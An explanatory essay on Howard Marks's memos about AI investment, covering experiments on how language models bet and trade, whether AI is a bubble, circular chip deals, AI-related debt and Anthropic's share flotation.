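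Whether AI models bet overconfidently depends on the test. In one game, Elm Wealth told four models to bet like a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor, and they staked about 7 to 12 times their money on stocks. At Claude's average of 10.8 times, a 9.3% move in the wrong direction would have wiped it out, and the US market has moved more than 9% on seven days since 2000. In a coin-flipping game, all four models had correctly applied the Kelly criterion, a formula for sizing bets, but they did not use it when betting on stocks. Under the formula, the right stake on an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning is a fifth of your money.

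The people who played against the models were even more overconfident. Counting stocks and bonds together, they bet 30 times their money on average, while the models bet between about 12 and 23 times theirs. Playing with pretend money encourages recklessness, but both the people and the models were doing so.

But Wang's models, which couldn't borrow, kept about half their money in cash. This makes it hard to call language models bold or timid by nature, and how much risk they take depends a lot on their instructions. When Elm Wealth had the stronger models read the firm's own book on how much to bet, Claude's average bet on stocks fell from 5.2 times its money to 1.7 times, and Gemini went from losing about half its money to making a profit. A rule in Wang's prompt to hold at least 30% cash in uncertain markets lowered one model's share in stocks by 30 percentage points. This supports the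 view that restraint is one of the easier things to give an AI, provided someone includes it in the instructions.

Models treat famous companies differently too. Zhu and colleagues gave a model price data for PetroChina, the state oil company, with its stock code visible. The model recommended buying more, calling it a "defensive blue-chip". When they hid the code but kept the same numbers, it declined to trade in all 25 trials. The model also called the drinks company Kweichow Moutai the "liquor leader", though the data didn't include what any company sells. It was relying on reputation, as investors did when they paid 80 times earnings for the Nifty Fifty.

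Wang found a milder version of this. In 38 of 43 comparisons, a model's portfolio moved more closely with the market when the model could see the companies' names, mostly because it held more stock. Seeing the names didn't help it choose better stocks.

There is less evidence that models cling to their first opinions. Many people hold on to shares that have fallen because selling would mean admitting a mistake. Wang's models instead tended to sell the stocks that were furthest below their highs. This didn't make them any money, since those stocks went on to beat the market by 0.32% over the next five days. The models did seem to ignore bad news about stocks they owned, selling 31.4% of them after a bad headline and 31.2% when Wang hid the headline. That might be stubbornness, but ignoring the news was also the right decision, because those stocks beat the market over the next 20 days.

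### Do AI traders herd?

Two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, tested language models for herding in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They used a classic laboratory experiment in which each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. People sometimes follow the crowd even when their own hint points the other way. The models relied mostly on their own hints and made more rational decisions than people had. But telling the models to maximise their profits could induce them to follow the crowd, which is rational in some versions of the experiment.

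Marks's hope about herding holds up fairly well if herding means copying others. But investors who think alike can all make the same trade without copying anyone. Zhu and colleagues found that their models tended to pick volatile stocks that had recently moved a lot, whereas the ordinary machine-learning programs tended to pick quieter ones. The models with the best and worst returns had broadly the same preferences. Wang's models, from three different companies, all favored good news.

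In other ways the models differ widely. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that in Alpha Arena's first season, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini often bet on falling prices, while Claude rarely did. Claude was still mostly betting on rising prices in the later rounds. Such differences might reduce the danger of everyone selling at once if customers are spread across several companies' models. If most customers use the same model, its habits could matter more than whether it follows other investors.

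### Investors who work with AI

Most investment firms use AI to help their staff rather than replace them. Firms such as JPMorgan and the hedge fund Balyasny have used it for tasks like reading news and drafting memos, but ThinkAdvisor reports that people usually still control the trades.

Research on human analysts gives this arrangement some support. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024), Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Junbo Wang and Baozhong Yang built an AI that predicted stock returns better than most analysts. People still did better on companies in financial distress and on those with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands. Combining human forecasts with those of the AI gave better results than the AI alone and avoided many of the worst errors. Oaktree specialises in distressed companies, so the analysts' advantage there fits Marks's belief that some people will keep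 an edge, at least in his own field. But the AI was older and much narrower than today's language models, and people may since have lost that advantage.

Language models also look better at parts of an analyst's job than at running a portfolio. Intelligent Alpha, a firm with a fund driven by language models, tests how well ten of them predict companies' earnings. For the fourth quarter of 2025, ChatGPT got the direction right 68% of the time, the best score so far. But large American companies beat analysts' forecasts roughly three quarters of the time, so if the test is whether a company will beat its forecast, someone who always answered yes might score higher. Even a correct earnings forecast makes money only if the share price doesn't already reflect it.

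The record of a fund that uses AI is also hard to interpret because a good result could come from the AI, from the people who decide when to overrule it, or from the skill that led the firm to adopt it early. Alexander Izydorczyk, who used to run data science at the hedge fund Coatue, recently wrote that no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge. He also warned that once such strategies do work, "you will not hear about it for a while", because their owners will keep them secret. Public tests therefore probably understate what the best private systems can do, though Izydorczyk's argument gives no basis for estimating by how much.

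In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital began letting its more than one million customers trade through Claude, ChatGPT and other assistants. Hong (2026) reports in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* that customers must approve every trade. That should stop an assistant from emptying an account by mistake. But it will improve the investments only if customers can tell a good suggestion from a bad one, and Marks thinks most people can't do that better than the AI.

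## Why a real technology can still be a bad investment

Marks thought more highly of AI in February than in December but gave the same cautious advice, because he believes a technology can change the world while many of the people who invest in it lose money. Their return depends on the price they pay and on how much of the benefit their companies can keep. The rest may go to customers, competitors or later owners.

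### Cars, radio and aeroplanes

In the December memo, Marks quoted Buffett's 1999 remark that the car was probably the most important invention of the first half of the 20th century, but only three of 2,000 car companies had survived. Investors' losses were somewhat smaller than that figure suggests, because General Motors bought rivals such as Oldsmobile and Cadillac, whose owners got something for their shares. But an investor in 1910 could have predicted motorways and suburbs and still bought shares in one of the many companies that failed.

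Marks also went back to radio, his main example in "bubble.com", and quoted a Wired article that compared it with aviation. Aviation shares lost 96% of their value between May 1929 and May 1932, nearly as much as radio shares. Excitement about aeroplanes explains only part of that loss, because the whole market collapsed in those years. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 89% at its worst, so $100 invested in large companies shrank to about $11, compared with $4 for aviation.

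Aviation investors were right about air travel, but the market overestimated how quickly the industry would become profitable, according to Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, researchers quoted by Wired. Delay alone can greatly reduce what a profit is worth to an investor. At a discount rate of 10%, $100 of profit due in five years is worth $62 today, but the same profit due in 15 years is worth only $24. An investor who correctly predicted the $100 but expected it 10 years too early could therefore pay more than twice what it was worth.

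### What a bust leaves behind

Marks took his distinction between bubbles around financial fads and bubbles around real technologies from *Boom*, by Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber. Hobart and Huber call the first kind "mean-reversion bubbles" and the second "inflection bubbles". They think inflection bubbles can do good because they raise money for experiments that patient investors would refuse to fund. Marks agreed, but added that the key is not to be one of the investors who lose their money.

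Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a fibre-optic network that it expects to earn $100 million a year. Too many rivals build networks, so it earns only $30 million a year. The company goes bankrupt, and a new owner buys the network for $200 million. That $30 million is a 3% return for the first owner but a 15% return for the second, who can cut prices and still do well. Customers get cheap internet access, largely at the first investors' expense.

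An AI bust might leave less behind than a railway or fibre bust. 网易's *霍华德·马克斯：一个外行对AI的思考，谁能从AI投资中赚到钱？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the November memo, notes that chips account for most of a data centre's cost. Railway tracks and fibre can stay useful for decades, but a chip may be out of date in a few years. Whoever bought a failed data centre would get a valuable building and power connection, but might have to buy new chips.

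### The lottery ticket

In June 2024, the startup Etched raised $120 million to build an AI chip that would compete with Nvidia's. Its chief executive said it would be the biggest company of all time if the current type of AI model stayed dominant, and would fail otherwise. Marks assumed that success would make Etched worth $1 trillion, a fifth of Nvidia's peak value, and, for simplicity, that investors had bought the whole company for $120 million.

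If the chance of success is 0.1%, the company's expected value is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion. That is 8.3 times the investment, even though the bet would fail 999 times out of 1,000. Marks calls this "lottery-ticket thinking": the payoff is so large that people stop asking whether the odds are reasonable.

On these numbers, the bet breaks even if the chance of success is about one in 8,300. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected value is $100 million, and the investor loses $20 million on average. Nobody can reliably tell a startup with a one-in-1,000 chance from one with a one-in-10,000 chance, so an investor who wants to buy can always choose a probability that justifies the price.

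Marks acknowledges that leading venture capitalists make this kind of calculation every day with great success. They also spread their money, but that helps less than it seems to when the odds are this long. A hundred independent bets like this one would cost $12 billion, and about 90% of the time, all of them would fail. Bets on rivals also aren't independent. If investors give each of 50 startups a 5% chance of replacing Nvidia, they are expecting two or three companies to replace it.

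### Five questions about a bubble

In the February memo, Marks split the question of whether AI is a bubble into five.

| Question | Marks's answer in February |
|---|---|
| Is the technology a fad or an illusion? | No, it is very real |
| Is its use a distant dream? | No, people already use it on a large scale |
| Are the builders of AI infrastructure behaving unwisely? | There is no reason to expect less waste than in earlier building rushes |
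| Will the infrastructure earn an adequate return? | Nobody can know yet, but the answer should be clear in ten years |
| Are the valuations of AI companies irrational? | It depends on the company |

Marks thought the prices of Microsoft, Amazon and Google were unlikely to prove ruinously high, because AI is only one part of their very profitable businesses. He wanted to see what prices OpenAI and Anthropic would fetch when they listed their shares. Some startups had billion-dollar valuations without having announced a product, and he called these lottery tickets.

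Marks was most confident about the first two questions, which are about technology. He left the last two largely open, though they matter most to an investor. Claude's tutorial had the same gap. Marks wrote that it dealt mostly with whether the technology and the demand were real, and that Claude acknowledged saying nothing about whether AI assets were priced appropriately. Claude had therefore argued that AI wasn't a bubble without considering prices, which determine whether something is a bubble.

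### Does a shortage rule out overbuilding?

An example shows why Marks didn't accept Claude's argument that a shortage of computing power ruled out overbuilding. Suppose customers want 120 units, data centres can supply 100, and builders are working on another 60. If demand grows by half before they finish, customers will want 180 units and there will still be a shortage. If it grows by only a fifth, they will want 144, and 16 of the 160 units will stand idle. The outcome depends on how fast demand grows, and in December one of Marks's younger advisers had told him that demand was incredibly hard to forecast, because in a year or two AI might be able to do 10 or 100 times as much.

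A shortage also depends on the price. A company that sells computing power for $8 when it costs $10 to provide will probably have more customers than it can serve, and it will lose money on each one. Marks mentioned in December that ChatGPT and similar services were said to lose money on each answer, but he didn't raise this concern about Claude in February.

In February, Marks welcomed the shift in capex from training to inference. The shift does reduce risk, because companies train a model in the hope that people will want it but add inference capacity for customers they already have. But an AI company can't stop training, since its customers may leave when a rival releases a better model. Much of the speculative spending therefore has to continue for as long as the companies keep competing on better models.

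Revenue also has to grow enough to justify the capex, so growth alone doesn't "validate" the spending, contrary to what Marks said. In December, he quoted a Financial Times column that expected close to half a trillion dollars of AI infrastructure spending in 2026. By June, the big cloud companies were planning to spend more than $600 billion, according to a report on Marks's interview with Prof G Markets. If those assets last six years on average and investors want a 10% return, $600 billion of capex has to bring in about $138 billion a year after electricity and other running costs. Six years of spending at that rate would have to bring in about $830 billion a year.

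In November, Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. This confirms that the building boom continued, but it is much weaker evidence that the boom will be profitable, because Nvidia's revenue is mostly other companies' capital spending. Evidence of a return has to come from spending by the people and businesses that use AI.

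### Circular revenue

Marks also warned in February that some AI revenue comes from circular deals between AI companies. In the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, two companies with fibre networks could buy capacity from each other and both report a profit without gaining an outside customer. In December, he quoted a New York Times report that Nvidia would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys or leases Nvidia's chips.

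For example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker has in effect spent $3 billion on shares in its customer. This is a good deal if the AI company later earns a lot from its own customers. If the AI company fails, the shares become worthless, and the chipmaker has lost the $3 billion despite having reported a profit on the chips.

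A circular deal ties the two companies' fortunes together and makes demand look more solid than it is, but it isn't necessarily a sham. Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at the broker JonesTrading, was harsher in October, saying that chipmakers had to subsidise purchases that otherwise wouldn't happen, Wallstreetcn reported.

Circular deals are probably too small to explain Nvidia's growth. Goldman Sachs estimated that they would make up 15% of Nvidia's sales in 2026. Even if they made up that share of the latest quarter's sales and none of the previous year's, the rest would still have grown by about 70%. The deals matter more for weaker companies that couldn't buy the chips without a supplier's help.

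### Why debt raises the stakes

When Marks wrote the December memo, large companies had funded much of AI from their profits, but they were beginning to borrow. By November 2026, AI-related borrowers had issued nearly $600 billion of debt that year, according to Goldman Sachs figures that 网易 cites from the November memo. About $400 billion of it was in the American market for investment-grade bonds, which borrowers with good credit issue. AI bonds now make up around 12% of Bloomberg's main index of investment-grade corporate bonds in dollars. Someone who owns a bond index fund may therefore be lending to the AI industry without having decided to.

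Debt makes an owner's gains and losses larger. Suppose a company builds a $100 million data centre with $80 million of borrowed money. If the data centre's value falls by 25%, the company loses all $20 million of its own money, and the lenders could recover only $75 million of their $80 million by selling the data centre. An owner without debt would have lost a quarter of the money and could wait for a recovery.

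Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, runs an AI investment fund. 虎嗅's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), which republishes an article from a WeChat account, reports that the fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026 with about fourfold leverage. Then its main holdings fell by more than 30% in a month. Its lenders demanded more cash, and in July it had to sell about $16 billion of shares at a discount within 36 hours. Roughly a day later, the US Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged, and the same shares jumped by 15% to 29%. An investor who held them without borrowing could have kept them throughout.

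Lenders can't count on one big success to make up for many failures, as shareholders can, Oaktree's co-chief executive Bob O'Leary explained in the December memo. Suppose an investor buys $10 of shares in each of ten AI companies. Nine fail, and the tenth rises twentyfold, so the investor has $200. Someone who lends $10 to each at 8% gets $10.80 back from the winner after a year. Even if the lender recovers 30 cents on the dollar from the other nine, the total is only $37.80 on $100 lent.

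Marks asked in December whether it was prudent to buy 30-year bonds from Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, that paid at most one percentage point more than US government bonds. A full point protects lenders better than he suggested. If they recover 40% after a default, the extra point covers their average loss even if the company has about a 40% chance of defaulting over the 30 years. Alphabet is surely safer than that, though the price of its bonds could still fall a lot. The same extra point would be far too little for a startup with large losses.

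He is more concerned about special-purpose vehicles. These are separate entities that a company sets up with partners, for instance to build a data centre that the company then rents. The vehicle borrows the money, so the debt doesn't appear in the company's accounts. The company often doesn't guarantee the debt either, and the lender relies on the rent for repayment. In the November memo, Marks pointed out that some data-centre leases let the tenant leave under certain conditions, which could cut off that rent.

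He also warned about loans that last longer than the chips securing them. If a company borrows $80 million against chips and repays it evenly over ten years, it still owes $40 million after five. If the chips are obsolete by then, the lender has almost no security for the remaining debt.

### Oaktree's and Brookfield's own investments

Marks disclosed in December that Oaktree had made a few investments in data centres, and that Brookfield was raising a $10 billion fund for AI infrastructure. He said both firms thought their decisions were prudent. Brookfield's investors included sovereign wealth funds and Nvidia, which sells chips for data centres. That looks rather like the circular deals he had questioned a few pages earlier, though he didn't make the comparison.

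These interests would give him a reason to favour AI infrastructure, but what he wrote about it wasn't especially favourable. In the November memo, he warned of opposition from local communities and shortages of electricity and cooling equipment, and concluded that results would probably vary more than for ordinary infrastructure. Oaktree could also profit from a bust. In December, Marks described how new owners might buy failed data centres from lenders at "pennies on the dollar", which is close to what a distressed-debt fund does. Since his firm could gain whether the boom continues or ends, it is hard to say which way its interests would bias him.

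### Marks's remarks from June to October

In June, Marks told Prof G Markets that investing ranges from analysing ordinary companies that people can understand to speculating on futuristic ones that nobody can describe. He placed AI stocks closer to speculation, which he defined as making a forecast without honestly allowing for the chance that it is wrong.

Marks thought the big cloud companies were the safer choice because their existing businesses could pay for what they were building. He considered Anthropic and Nvidia riskier, but thought they had "a high probability" of still being successful in five or ten years. The host objected that investors valued companies such as Anthropic for their growth, so perhaps profits didn't matter yet. Marks offered to bet that nobody could predict Anthropic's 2036 net earnings to within 50%.

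A company can be very likely to succeed and still be impossible to value. Anthropic would be a great success whether it earned $50 billion or $300 billion in 2036, but a price that makes sense if it earns $300 billion could be disastrous for investors if it earns $50 billion.

In October, Marks told Bloomberg that he didn't think the market had reached a true bubble. According to Wallstreetcn, he reasoned that a bubble needs investors who are oblivious to risk, and investors could hardly be oblivious when so many people were asking about a bubble. This is one of his weaker arguments, because investors can talk about a bubble constantly and still expect to sell before it bursts. People kept buying after Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned of "irrational exuberance" in 1996, and after Marks published his own warning, "bubble.com", in January 2000.

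The valuation figures in the same report are better evidence. The five largest technology stocks sold at about 23 times the next year's expected earnings, compared with about 65 times just before the peak in 2000. But this comparison depends on forecasts. If earnings are half what analysts expect, the actual ratio is 46. Another measure, which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, stood at about 41 for the American market, close to its record of 44. It doesn't rely on forecasts, but it makes a market look expensive when profits have grown quickly for good reasons.

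### How many things an investor has to get right

In the November memo, Marks first listed six things an AI investor has to get at least roughly right: the technology, the demand for computing power, the competition, who benefits, the availability of finance, and the timing. He then asked eleven questions, including how AI works, who will profit, whether today's leaders will last, and what borrowing to fund AI means for the credit markets.

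Four independent judgements, each with a 60% chance of being right, have a 13% chance of all being right. With six, the chance is 0.6 to the power of 6, or about 5%.

The six judgements aren't independent, however. If AI improves quickly, demand will probably be strong and lenders will be more willing to lend. Suppose the first judgement has a 60% chance of being right, and each later one has an 80% chance if the earlier ones were right. The investor then has about a 20% chance of getting all six right. But correlation also means that the judgements can go wrong together. An investor who owns a chipmaker, a data centre and an AI company may think these are three different bets, but a fall in demand could hurt all of them at once.

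A low chance of being right is a better reason to keep a position small than to stay out, which fits Marks's advice. A 5% chance of making 30 times your money is a good bet on average, as long as the 5% estimate is realistic and the stake is small.

The form of an investment also matters. 网易 reports that Marks compared a shareholder in an AI company with a lender to a data centre that has a long lease. The shareholder has to be right about technology, competition, pricing power, earnings and valuation. The lender mainly has to judge the tenant's credit, the contract, the power supply and what the assets will be worth later. If careful work gives the lender a 90% chance of being right on each of those four, and they are independent, the lender will be right on all four about 66% of the time. In exchange for this greater safety, the lender gives up the chance of a huge gain.

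Marks also asked Claude how predictable AI was. Claude gave it 3 out of 10 overall, with 6 or 7 for the direction of the technology but only about 2 for how soon the profits would come, how large they would be and who would get them. These scores are opinions with no method behind them, but they did little to promote Claude's maker, which was about to sell shares to the public.

Competition is a large part of the uncertainty, since most of the benefit could go to customers. But a company that has something others can't copy can charge high prices, as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC already do. Marks noted that few people had heard of OpenAI or Anthropic a few years ago, so a company that is little known today could overtake them.

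Marks recommended "calibrated humility", which means investing despite the uncertainty but limiting the size and risk of the investment. His questions for investors include how many things have to go right for an acceptable return, and how much they could lose if the main assumption is wrong. Even an investor who owns only an index fund can already have a large position in AI. According to JPMorgan figures in the memo, AI-related companies produced about two thirds of the rise in the S&P 500 since January 2024.

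### The autumn fall in AI shares

AI shares began to fall soon after reaching records in October 2026. On 30 October, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was down almost 3% at one point, and Intel fell by nearly 30%. Marks appeared on the business channel CNBC that day, and 金融界 reports that he called such setbacks healthy, saying that occasional losses are the best protection against irrational exuberance.

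On 5 November, the worst day of the sell-off, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, which left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the sell-off to worries about financing and returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

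Marks had been raising the first two worries for a year, but the fall doesn't show whether he was right. A 12% drop is fairly ordinary for shares like these, and a bubble can go through several drops of this size before it bursts. To match the losses in aviation after 1929, chip stocks would have to fall another 95% from where they ended November.

A lower price also doesn't mean that AI shares have become cheap. Duprey gives the example of a share that falls from $100 to $80 while an investor's estimate of its yearly earnings in five years falls from $5 to $3. The share was selling at 20 times those earnings and now sells at 26.7 times, so it has become more expensive.

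### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, eight days after the November memo. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and a 17% rise on the first day raised that to roughly $1.75 trillion.

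Marks had said in February that he would wait to see what valuation a flotation produced. In December, he had listed the absence of a craze for new shares "with prices doubling in a day" among the arguments against a bubble. A rise of 17% is far short of that, which is mildly reassuring.

Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) that Anthropic's shares had dropped below $83 within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above that price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The company's value had risen from under $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion in little more than a week. Its long-term prospects are unlikely to have changed that much, so the swing mostly shows how unsure investors are. The offering also covered only about 5% of the company, and when so few shares are available, a small number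 of eager or frightened investors can move the price a lot.

Li Lu, another value investor and the chairman of Himalaya Capital, had expected trouble. 虎嗅's *李录出席哥伦比亚商学院第36届格雷厄姆与多德论坛，谈AI、中国转型与全球秩序* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave in October, cites a flotation at $2 trillion as an example of money crowding irrationally into AI while other excellent companies sold at low prices. Anthropic sold its shares at a lower valuation than that, but two weeks later buyers were paying more.

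The price isn't obviously absurd. Ignoring dividends and new shares, someone who bought at $83 would make 10% a year for ten years if Anthropic earned about $195 billion in 2036 and its shares then sold at 20 times earnings. A technology company can earn that much, since Nvidia made $65.3 billion in its latest quarter. The buyer would make nearly 15% a year if Anthropic's earnings were 50% higher than this, and less than 3% a year if they were 50% lower. In June, Marks was betting that people's estimates would miss by more than 50%.
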